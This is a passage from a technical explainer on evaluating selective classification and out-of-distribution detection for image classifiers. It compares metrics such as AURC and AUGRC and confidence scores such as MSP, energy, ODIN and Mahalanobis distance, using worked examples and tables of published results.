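Both corrections, E-AURC and normalised AURC, reintroduce the problem with AUROC. Network 2 ranks all its errors last, so both of its values are 0, the best possible. For network 1, they are 0.038 and 0.42. The two metrics can therefore help to judge a score, but not to decide which of two classifiers to deploy.

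### A few confident errors can decide the result

AURC also gives a great deal of weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error in position $j$ adds $1/k$ to the selective risk at every level $k$ from $j$ onwards, so its total contribution to AURC is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=j}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

The sum includes the largest terms only if the error is near the top. Score B ranks a misclassified input second, and this error contributes 0.193 of the score's AURC of 0.356. In a test set of 10,000 inputs, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle.

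A better ranking can therefore have a worse AURC. Suppose a classifier makes two errors on ten inputs:

| Positions of the two errors | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Accuracy is 80% in both rows. The first ranking puts more pairs in the right order, but its AURC is much higher because the first prediction the system accepts is an error.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) compared two methods on CIFAR-10. One was DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an option to abstain, and the other was a score based on the entropy of dropout-averaged softmax outputs. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and higher AUROC but worse AURC. Its classifier made 446 errors, and four of them caused the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve, up to a coverage of about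 27%. The images behind both methods' most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled in the dataset, so AURC may penalize a classifier most for mistakes in the test labels.

Three of the people behind this criticism, including Jaeger, had recommended AURC two years earlier. Their new proposal replaces selective risk with the generalised risk, which divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones:

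$$\text{generalised risk} = \frac{w(t)}{N}$$

Selective risk is the chance that the system's answer is wrong for a scan it has accepted, which is useful to a patient who knows their scan was accepted. Generalised risk is the chance that a scan will be accepted and answered wrongly, before anyone knows whether the system will accept it. If the system accepts one scan out of ten and gets it wrong, the selective risk is 100% and the generalised risk is 10%.

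The AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. Averaging over the ten levels in the example gives 0.17 for score A and 0.22 for score B. An error in position $j$ now contributes $(N-j+1)/N^2$, so its weight decreases linearly down the ranking. In a set of 10,000 inputs, an error in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

Traub and colleagues also derive AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC:

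$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

In the ten-input example, five inputs are correctly classified ID inputs, so acc is 0.5. The AUROCs for joint rejection are 0.92 for A and 0.72 for B, and the formula gives 0.145 and 0.195. Both values are 0.025 less than the averages over ten levels, because the formula gives the continuous area under straight lines joining the ten points, starting from zero. The difference is $(1-\text{acc})/2N$, which is at most 0.00005 for 10,000 inputs.

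AUGRC equals the probability that, of two random inputs, the first is misclassified and scores at least as high as the second. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that both are misclassified or that an error outranks a correct answer, but that probability is twice the AUGRC.

Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet lost to dropout averaging because its accuracy was lower. Multiplied by 1,000, the AUGRC term that contains AUROC is 21.7 for ConfidNet and 23.1 for dropout averaging, a small advantage for ConfidNet. The term that depends only on accuracy is 35.6 for ConfidNet and 30.0 for dropout averaging, a larger advantage for dropout averaging.

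Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. Each measure gave stable rankings when they resampled the test images, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. AURC's heavier weighting of high-confidence errors may still suit a system that answers only the tenth of inputs it is most confident about. Such errors hurt that system badly, and AUGRC may understate the harm. However, the system's designers could simply measure selective risk at 10% coverage.

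### Coverages that nobody would use

Ao and colleagues' objection to averaging over impractical coverages applies to AURC, E-AURC and AUGRC. In the ten-input example, score A has a much better AURC than score B, but the two have the same selective risk at coverages of 80% and above. Choosing A over B would therefore not help a system that must answer at least 80% of its inputs.

Ao and colleagues propose measuring the excess area only from the coverage that equals the classifier's accuracy up to 100%. For a classifier with 83% accuracy, a perfect ranking has no errors below 83% coverage, so they count only the area above that point. This changed their comparison of two ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy:

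| Classifier | Accuracy | E-AURC × 1,000 | Excess area above the accuracy level × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 83.3% | 25.3 | 6.45 |
| ConvNext | 83.5% | 42.1 | 6.38 |

ViT's large advantage came almost entirely from coverages at which the system would reject more than a sixth of its inputs. However, the coverage at which the area starts depends on the classifier's accuracy. The area covers 40 percentage points of coverage for a classifier with 60% accuracy and only five for one with 95%, so areas are hard to compare when accuracies differ widely.

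Jaeger and colleagues accept that a particular range of coverages or a single threshold may be more appropriate when the application is known, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for such cases. An average over all coverages is most useful to researchers who develop methods for applications they can't foresee.

### What counts as coverage, and how many inputs are OOD

Papers also differ in how they define coverage when a test set contains OOD inputs. Li and colleagues count accepted OOD inputs as errors but define coverage as the share of ID inputs accepted. With their definition, we record the selective risk each time the system accepts another ID input, then average the seven values. The average is 0.177 for score A and 0.313 for score B, compared with 0.222 and 0.356 when coverage includes all inputs.

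The definition of coverage also affects what AURC rewards. Suppose a score ranks the five correctly classified inputs first. If coverage includes all inputs, the order of the remaining five doesn't affect AURC, because all five are errors. With ID-only coverage, AURC is 0.065 if the misclassified inputs come before the OOD inputs and 0.135 if they come after. ID-only coverage therefore rewards a score for separating misclassified inputs from OOD inputs, which is part of OOD detection, even though joint rejection treats the two groups alike.

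An operator can observe the share of all inputs that the system accepts, but can't calculate ID-only coverage without knowing which inputs were OOD. But ID-only coverage stays the same when the share of OOD inputs changes. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of ID inputs, and its threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs it classifies correctly, 40% of those it misclassifies, and 40% of OOD inputs.

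| OOD share of inputs | Coverage of all inputs | Coverage of ID inputs | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 92% | 2% |
| 10% | 87% | 92% | 7% |
| 50% | 66% | 92% | 32% |

Selective risk equals one minus precision when the inputs that should be kept are the positive class. It therefore changes with the base rate of those inputs, even if the classifier, score and threshold stay the same.

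This effect can dominate AURC. Jaeger and colleagues tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier with two sets of OOD images, leaving out misclassified CIFAR-10 images, as they recommend for new classes. The AURC, multiplied by 1,000, was 198 with 10,000 images from TinyImageNet and 429 with 26,032 images from SVHN. MSP detected the two sets almost equally well, with AUROCs of 96.9% and 95.8%. Geifman and colleagues' formula gives about 184 and 409 for a perfect ranking of the same mixtures, so nearly all of the difference in AURC came from the number of OOD images.

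The software used to compute AURC can also change the result. Jaeger and colleagues found that one earlier program ordered inputs with tied scores arbitrarily, as if a threshold could separate them. Another let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that any threshold could reach, which favoured methods that gave many inputs the same top score. Both faults matter most for very confident networks, whose MSPs often round to 1.

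## What scores built for OOD detection do to failure prediction

Many OOD detectors for a trained classifier keep the network and its predicted labels but replace MSP with another score computed from the logits or features. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) separates scores that use the network's outputs from methods that reshape the features before scoring. Changing the score does not change accuracy, so AUROC is a fair way to compare these scores on failure prediction.

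### Maximum logit and energy

The maximum logit score is the top logit before softmax:

$$S_{\text{ML}}(x) = \max_i v_i$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that combines all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(v_i)$$

They call the negative of this number the energy, so a familiar input should have low energy and a high score. Both scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how the three scores are related:

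$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{ML}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore consider MSP a biased score for OOD detection. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Using energy instead of MSP reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the datasets.

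The same equation shows what energy does to failure prediction. Rearranged, it gives

$$S_{\text{energy}} = S_{\text{ML}} - \log S_{\text{MSP}}$$

The last term adds only about 0.1 when the MSP is 90%, so energy and the maximum logit usually rank confident predictions in much the same order. If two inputs have the same top logit, energy gives the higher score to the one with the lower MSP, which is the wrong order for predicting errors.

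Liu and colleagues also argue that energy reflects the density of the inputs. Standard training doesn't guarantee this, because the cross-entropy loss alone doesn't determine the energy score. Adding 10 to every logit for one image raises its energy score by 10 but leaves its loss unchanged.

### A case where energy and MSP disagree

Suppose the three-breed classifier receives a clear photograph of a Siamese, a photograph of a cat that might be a Siamese or a Persian, and a photograph of a car.

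| Input | Logits (Siamese, Persian, beagle) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score | Average lead of top logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Siamese | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 4 | 4.17 | 2.5 |
| Ambiguous cat | 6, 5.8, 1 | 55% | 6 | 6.60 | 2.6 |
| Car | 2, 0, −1 | 84% | 2 | 2.17 | 2.5 |

MSP gives the car the same score as the clear Siamese and ranks both above the ambiguous cat. Energy ranks both cats above the car, which is the right order for OOD detection, but it also ranks the ambiguous cat above the clear one. If the softmax probabilities are accurate, a system using energy would accept an answer with a 45% chance of being wrong before one with a 16% chance.

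Energy responds to evidence for any of the breeds, and the image of the ambiguous cat gives strong evidence for two. MSP depends instead on how far the evidence for one breed exceeds the evidence for the others.

### ODIN

ODIN modifies MSP in two ways. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide the logits by a temperature $T$, often as high as 1,000:

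$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(v_k/T)}$$

At a very high temperature, every class has a probability close to $1/K$. The small differences that remain are approximately

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K^2 T}\sum_{i}\left(\max_k v_k - v_i\right)$$

so the score ranks inputs by the average lead of the top logit over the others. A close runner-up then has no more influence than any other class. In the example, the ambiguous cat trails by only 0.2 on Persian but leads by 5 on beagle, and its average lead is slightly larger than the clear Siamese's. The temperature doesn't restore the level of the logits, so the car still ties with the clear Siamese.

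ODIN's second change is to adjust the image before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

ODIN's input perturbation moves every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability. Liang and colleagues found that this probability usually rises more for ID images, which widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. The perturbed score also reflects the network's sensitivity to its input, which the logits alone do not contain. However, the perturbation raises the probability of the predicted class whether or not that class is correct.

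For a CIFAR-10 network tested against cropped TinyImageNet images, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. The gain was much smaller when the OOD classes were similar to the training classes. For a network trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested against the other 20, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which a deployed system would seldom have.

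### Scores computed from the features

A three-breed classifier with 768 features reduces them to three logits. The features can therefore vary in at least 765 independent directions without changing any logit. If an image of a car has ordinary logits and its features are unusual only in those directions, no score based only on the logits could detect it.

**ReAct** stays closest to the logits. Krumpl and colleagues describe it as clipping abnormal activations, meaning that it limits each feature to a maximum value $c$:

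$$\bar{z}_j = \min(z_j, c)$$

The detector then recomputes the logits from the clipped features and usually uses their energy as the score. Clipping discards how far a feature exceeded the cap. This helps OOD detection when a few extreme features give an OOD input its high score, but a large feature can also be good evidence for the correct class.

**Mahalanobis distance** compares the features with the average features $\mu_c$ of each training class. The version in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is

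$$S(x) = \max_c\; -(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the features' usual spread. The score uses the distance to the nearest class and discards the distances to all the others, although those determine how ambiguous the label is. Suppose there are two equally common classes whose features have normal distributions with the same spread. An image at squared distances of 10 and 11 from them has only a 62% chance of belonging to the nearer class. One at squared distances of 12 and 40 almost certainly belongs to the nearer class, yet the Mahalanobis score ranks it below the first.

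**Nearest-neighbour** scores avoid the assumption of a normal distribution by comparing an input with individual training examples:

$$S(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training feature vector. The score depends on how close the neighbours are but ignores their labels. An image whose neighbours are half Siamese and half Persian can score as high as one whose neighbours are all Siamese.

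**ViM** combines energy with the residual, which measures how unusual the features are. *ViM* (2022) first moves the origin of the feature space to $o = -W^{+}b$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix, which removes the constants $b$ from the formula for the logits. It then finds the principal subspace, the directions in which the training features vary most from this origin. The residual $r(x)$ is the part of $z-o$ outside that subspace. For models with 768 features, the settings in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) assign 512 directions to the principal subspace and leave 256 for the residual.

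ViM turns the length of the residual into an extra "virtual" logit:

$$v_0 = \alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert$$

The constant $\alpha$ matches the average virtual logit to the average top logit on training data. After applying softmax to all $K+1$ logits, ViM rejects inputs whose virtual class has a high probability. This ranks inputs in the same order as

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert$$

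*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the residual uses feature information that the logits lose. But the residual doesn't compare classes and isn't designed to correct energy's difficulty with ambiguous inputs, so ViM has that difficulty too.

### Testing the scores on failure prediction

Zhu and colleagues tested several of these scores on three networks, ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet, each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured accuracy, AURC, excess AURC, FPR95, AUROC and AUPR in both directions, and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives AUROC for failure prediction, in percent.

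| Dataset | Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ReAct | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | **90.1** | 85.0 | 84.7 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | **93.1** | 90.6 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | **93.1** | 89.6 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | **84.9** | 77.7 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | **88.5** | 85.6 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 81.0 |
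| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | **86.2** | 79.1 | 78.0 | 68.1 | 75.7 |

MSP did best in every row. Its lead over ReAct was one point on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet but 18 points on CIFAR-100 with DenseNet. Energy and the maximum logit had similar results in every row, as the equation relating them suggests.

The other measures show the same pattern. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, AURC multiplied by 1,000 was 89 with MSP, 129 with energy and 168 with ODIN, and FPR95 was 66%, 74% and 80%, respectively. All of these scores still ranked errors better than chance, so they retained some information about the label.

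Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which had accuracies of 70% and 76%. The OOD scores were again worse than MSP at failure prediction, but the same study confirmed that they detected OOD inputs effectively.

ODIN's poor results also depend on its settings, because settings chosen to detect OOD inputs may not suit failure prediction. In *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) chose its temperature and image adjustment to detect misclassifications. They report that ODIN then had a similar AUROC to MSP and the other methods they compared. ODIN is identical to MSP when $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, so a search that includes these values can always select MSP.

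### Where energy's advantage comes from

Energy can improve OOD detection without better separating OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs. Xia and Bouganis showed this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, using iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as the OOD data. The network misclassified 19% of ID images.

Energy was better than MSP at separating OOD inputs from all ID inputs. But when the comparison included only correctly classified ID images, the AUROC was 94.1% for energy and 94.2% for MSP, so energy's advantage must have come from the misclassified images. Energy gave these images higher scores, closer to those of correctly classified images, and so ranked more of them above the OOD inputs.

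The energy score improves OOD detection but makes errors harder to find. The AUROC for failure prediction fell from 90.4% with MSP to 82.1% with energy. Joint rejection also gets worse, because energy lets more errors through without rejecting more OOD inputs.

For example, MSP gives the ambiguous cat from earlier a low score because the probability is split between two breeds, while energy gives it a high score because both breeds have large logits. If the classifier picks the wrong breed, using energy instead of MSP moves this error towards the top of the ranking.

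iNaturalist is only one of the nine OOD datasets that Xia and Bouganis used. The next table shows AUROC in percent for separating several groups from correctly classified images, so its first column of results measures failure prediction. The near classes also come from ImageNet. Entropy here means the negative of the softmax entropy, which is high when the network concentrates its probability on few classes.

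| Score | Misclassified images | Near classes | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | **90.4** | 85.6 | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| Entropy | 90.1 | **85.9** | **94.9** | 93.8 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 82.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 |
| Residual | 47.6 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 82.8 |
| ViM | 80.6 | 78.9 | 90.1 | **98.5** |

Only part of energy's gains came from moving misclassified images up the ranking. Energy also separated OOD images from correct answers better on textures. On images of colorectal tissue, it reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 30% to 5% at a threshold that kept 95% of correct answers. On near classes, however, energy was worse than MSP even at separating OOD images from correct answers. Near classes may produce large logits for the training classes they resemble, much as ambiguous ID images do.

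The residual was close to random at failure prediction, as expected of a measure that ignores the classes. Its usefulness for OOD detection varied widely. On frames from colonoscopy videos, its AUROC was 38%, and adding it to energy, as ViM does, raised the share of OOD images accepted from 14% to 45%. ViM's good results on textures did not carry over to these frames.

Entropy came closest to helping both tasks. It scored 0.3 points below MSP on failure prediction and raised average AUROC for the OOD datasets only slightly, from 91.0% to 91.8%. It uses the whole softmax output, so it can distinguish an input whose probability is split between two classes from one whose probability outside the top class is spread over many. Like MSP, though, it discards the overall level of the logits.

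### Why calibration leaves the ranking almost unchanged

A calibrated score can still be useless for ranking, as with the earlier classifier that gave every answer an MSP of 95% and was right 95% of the time. Correcting MSP's overconfidence, a common complaint, is therefore not necessarily a better remedy than replacing it.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by dividing the epistemic part of the loss into calibration loss and grouping loss. Calibration loss comes from the gap between a score and how often the classifier is right on inputs with that score. Grouping loss arises because inputs with the same score can have different chances of being classified correctly. The classifier with an MSP of 95% for every answer has no calibration loss, but it gives any doubtful answers the same score as the almost certain ones.

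The most common calibration method is temperature scaling, usually with $T$ fitted on held-out data. It can change the order of the MSPs only when there are more than two classes, and only between inputs whose remaining probabilities are spread differently over the other classes. In the three-input example, the clear Siamese has a higher MSP than the ambiguous cat until $T$ reaches about 28. ODIN applies the same scaling at temperatures high enough to reverse the order of such pairs.

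Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature in two ways and measured AUROC for failure prediction:

| Dataset | Network | No scaling | Fitted on held-out data | Fitted on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 90.76 | 89.15 | 90.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 93.24 | 92.30 | 93.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 92.87 | 91.05 | 93.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | 85.00 | 84.66 | 85.01 |
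| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 87.75 | 87.55 | 87.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.46 | 85.82 | 86.48 |

Even fitting the temperature on the test data, which a real system could not do, never raised AUROC by more than a quarter of a point. Fitting it on held-out data lowered AUROC in every row.

Training a network to be better calibrated can also fail to improve failure prediction. Focal loss, which reduces the weight of easy examples, cut the average gap between ResNet110's confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 15.0 to 5.7 percentage points, but the network's AUROC for failure prediction fell slightly, from 84.9% to 84.6%. Calibration still matters to anyone who acts on the probability itself, for example when weighing the harm of a wrong diagnosis against the burden of a referral.

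### Newer tests

Later work has found that, even for OOD detection, the benefit of using scores not based on softmax depends heavily on the network. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on two modern ImageNet networks, the transformer Swin-B and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B. The figures below show each score's average FPR95 over five far OOD datasets, with those for ViM and GEN taken from another paper.

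| Score | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61% | 78% |
| Energy | 78% | 50% |
| ReAct | 59% | 52% |
| ViM | 60% | 52% |
| GEN | **50%** | **48%** |

On Swin-B, replacing MSP with energy would make OOD detection much worse, with no improvement to offset any loss in failure prediction. GEN, a generalised form of entropy, uses only the softmax probabilities and detected OOD inputs better than MSP with both networks. That makes it a natural candidate for improving both tasks, although these results measure only OOD detection.

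In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues tested a wide range of scores on ID and OOD inputs together, so a score could make up for weak failure prediction by catching more OOD inputs. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a transformer, DeiT-B, on ImageNet. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better. The figures are comparable only within a column because each column has a different mix of inputs.

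| Score | CIFAR-100 with near OOD | CIFAR-100 with far OOD | ImageNet with near OOD | ImageNet with far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | **203** | 368 | **241** | 98 |
| Maximum logit | 204 | 346 | 303 | 157 |
| Energy | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| ODIN | 220 | 359 | 322 | 192 |
| ReAct | 214 | **336** | 291 | 132 |
| Mahalanobis | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |
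| ViM | 271 | 359 | 300 | 140 |
| KL matching | 306 | 525 | 249 | **93** |

KL matching compares the softmax output with a typical output for each class. MSP was always the best of these scores against near OOD inputs. Against far OOD inputs, most of the other scores beat it on CIFAR-100, but only KL matching did on ImageNet. Li and colleagues chose the other scores' settings using OOD validation images, so these results may overstate how well those scores perform.

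The two tasks also conflict on data other than photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) examined a classifier that labels recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. MSP barely distinguished ID recordings from OOD ones, but it still helped predict how well the classifier would perform, except at very high confidence. A generative method, which models the recordings themselves, was much better at OOD detection. The study proposes using both an OOD detector and an uncertainty estimate, and referring a recording to an expert if either flags it.

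## Which failures count when the inputs change

Suppose someone slightly blurs a photograph of a Siamese cat and the breed classifier still answers "Siamese". A user who only wants right answers would accept this one, but a user who wants to know when inputs stop resembling the training photographs would reject it. Anyone testing a reject option therefore has to choose whether to evaluate its scores against the failure label, which records whether the classifier's answer is wrong, or the outlier label, which records whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

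The outlier label itself has two versions, because researchers disagree about covariate shift. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, note that the developers of Generalized ODIN counted every input under covariate shift as OOD. Later "full-spectrum" tests count such inputs as ID, on the grounds that a good classifier should cope with them. The three ways of marking give these decisions:

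| Input and answer | Outlier label, any shift | Outlier label, new classes only | Failure label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Siamese, "Siamese" | keep | keep | keep |
| Clear Siamese, "Persian" | keep | keep | **reject** |
| Blurred Siamese, "Siamese" | **reject** | keep | keep |
| Blurred Siamese, "Persian" | **reject** | keep | **reject** |
| Car, any breed | **reject** | **reject** | **reject** |

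All three labels agree on the car and on the clear Siamese that the classifier gets right. The first version of the outlier label rejects a right answer on the blurred photograph, and the second accepts a wrong one. If a test includes new classes, every answer on them counts as a failure, so scoring against the failure label amounts to joint rejection.

### A substitute for the stated purpose

Jaeger and colleagues argue that, given its stated goal, research on OOD detection tests the wrong thing. Papers on the subject commonly begin by warning that a classifier may fail silently when its inputs differ from the training data, and that a safe system must catch the wrong answers. They then measure how well a score identifies inputs from another dataset, which Jaeger and colleagues call a surrogate task, and seldom show that the score catches wrong answers. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that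 when a test has a defined classifier and the aim is to detect its errors, the classifier's actual errors should determine which inputs count as failures.

They also object that the outlier label is subjective under covariate shift. Every new photograph differs a little from the training set, and the data don't determine how much blur puts one outside the distribution. Labeling failures doesn't require that boundary, because the blurred cat's breed is known and the classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

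Another complaint is that tests of OOD detectors relied on new classes and used almost no datasets with covariate shift, such as images from new hospitals or with artificial corruptions. People who study whether classifiers stay accurate under changing conditions have collected many such datasets. Jaeger and colleagues find even the term "near OOD" misleading, since a familiar class in an unfamiliar setting is nearer to the training data than a new class is, and may be a more common cause of errors.

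In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues criticize the detectors because uncertainty about the label doesn't show whether an input comes from another distribution. Jaeger and colleagues would keep a score based on that uncertainty if it catches errors, and would change the test instead. Both criticisms can be right, because Li and colleagues want to detect inputs from another distribution, while Jaeger and colleagues want to catch errors.

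### When the outlier label is the right one

The outlier label is the natural choice for systems such as anomaly detectors, which don't predict classes and so have no right or wrong answers. An unfamiliar input can also be worth flagging when a classifier's answer is right. Yang and colleagues defend detecting new classes for data collection and for continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its initial training. For example, if a classifier that sorts wildlife photographs into birds, mammals and reptiles labels a previously unrecorded species of bird "bird", the photograph would not be flagged under the failure label because the answer is correct, but a biologist would want to see it.

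Monitoring is a similar case. After a hospital replaces a scanner, its classifier may still get most scans right, but staff can't know that until somebody checks a sample, because the error rate measured on the old machine's scans no longer describes the new ones. A detector that flags the new scans gives staff a reason to check. Under the failure label, though, every alarm on a correctly classified scan would count as a mistake.

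Labeling an input an outlier requires knowing the training distribution. That knowledge is often missing for vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with class names that the user types in. If the developer has not published the collection, the user can't tell whether a photograph resembles the training data, but can still call it out of distribution if it belongs to none of the listed classes. A wolf would be OOD for a list of cat and dog breeds even if the model had seen thousands of captioned pictures of wolves, and adding "wolf" to the list would make it ID without retraining. The failure label is easier to apply to such a model because it requires only the list and the correct answer.

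### FD-Shifts: one test for many kinds of failure

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare scores from several research communities under the same conditions. It covers six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam), a set of tissue images (CAMELYON17) and BREEDS, a regrouping of ImageNet classes into 13 broad categories. For each, they first tested the scores on ordinary ID images and then on one or more shifts:

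- **Corruptions.** They applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR images at five strengths.
- **Unseen subclasses.** The correct label is a known broad class, but the particular kind of object was missing from training. They count images from new places, such as another hospital, in this group too.
- **New classes.** Some came from other datasets. Others came from holding back 40% of a dataset's own classes during training.

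The scores included MSP, softmax entropy, the maximum logit, versions of each averaged over 50 runs with dropout, and Mahalanobis distance. Three more came from methods that train a network to estimate its own reliability: ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and the confidence output of DeVries and Taylor. The classifiers were convolutional networks of various sizes and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet. Most results are averages over five training runs. The main measure was AURC, the error rate among accepted inputs averaged over all levels of coverage.

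The transformer's results on CIFAR-100 show how much the conclusion depends on the distribution shift. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and AUROC and accuracy are percentages.

| Test images | Accuracy | AURC, MSP | AURC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 91.6 | **14.2** | 21.4 | **90.3** | 83.0 |
| Unseen subclasses | 79.9 | **70** | 158 | **81.8** | 57.6 |
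| Corrupted images | 77.0 | **69** | 83 | **87.3** | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classes | 45.2 | 238 | **219** | 91.9 | **94.3** |

Mahalanobis distance is better than MSP only in the last row, the only one that the usual test of OOD detectors would include. The second row comes from a separate network, which was trained to recognise broad classes such as "flowers" from four of each class's five subclasses and tested on the fifth. Random scores would have an AURC of about 201 on these images, so Mahalanobis distance, at 158, is not much better than guessing.

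The corrupted images caused slightly more errors than the unseen subclasses but weakened Mahalanobis distance as a predictor of errors much less. A plausible reason is that heavy corruption both moves an image's features away from the training examples and makes the classifier more likely to be wrong, so distance remains somewhat predictive of errors. An unseen kind of flower may also have unusual features, but its correct label is still "flowers".

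None of the newer methods consistently beat the simple softmax scores across all the datasets. MSP, with or without dropout averaging, was best or close to best on ordinary images and under covariate shift. The maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance did best on new classes far from the training classes, but had no consistent advantage on new classes near them.

Several methods also did well only in conditions like those of their original tests. On tissue images with no shift, the DeepGamblers abstention score had an AURC of 4.1, compared with 10.1 for MSP from a convolutional network. On images from the new source, its AURC was 218, compared with 143 for MSP. Results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs, so Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs instead of five. ConfidNet beat MSP on both sets of tissue images, but on ordinary wildlife photographs its AURC was more than twice that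 of MSP.

The benchmark also tested the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in practice. In theory, disagreement between dropout runs should be better at detecting new classes, and the average entropy of the runs should be better at predicting ordinary errors. Average entropy did predict ordinary errors slightly better, but it was usually no worse at detecting new classes, and sometimes clearly better. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, its AURC was 429, compared with 453 for disagreement (lower is better). Jaeger and colleagues concluded that these measures don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

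### What the test on new classes leaves out

In the last row of the table, the ID images are only those that the classifier labelled correctly. Jaeger and colleagues removed the misclassified ones because neither label suited a test of detecting new classes. The outlier label would reward a score for keeping these images, while the failure label would penalise it for doing so. The result under the failure label would then also depend on how well the score detects misclassifications, when the test was meant to measure only the detection of new classes.

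They kept AURC as the measure so that the classifier's accuracy would still count. A less accurate classifier leaves fewer ID images in the test, which raises the share of OOD images and therefore the AURC. Differences in that share also explain most of the increase from 14 to 238 between the first and last rows. Even a perfect ranking of the images in the last test would have an AURC of about 189, so only the comparison between scores within that row is informative.

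Removing the misclassified images means the evaluation doesn't show how well a score works when all three groups are present, but the AUROCs in the table can be used to estimate this. Mahalanobis distance is 2.4 points better than MSP at separating correctly classified images from new classes, and 7.3 points worse at separating them from misclassified ones. If those figures and the 8.4% error rate stayed the same, MSP would have the higher AUROC for joint rejection whenever OOD images made up less than about a fifth of all inputs. Anyone whose system mostly receives familiar images would therefore choose the wrong score by relying on the row that favours Mahalanobis distance.

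### ImageNet-OOD: new classes without a new look

An image from a new class usually differs from the training images in other ways, because it comes from a dataset with different cameras, subjects and selection rules. A detector might respond to those differences rather than to the new class. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD, one of the datasets in Li and colleagues' experiments, to separate the change in class from these other differences.

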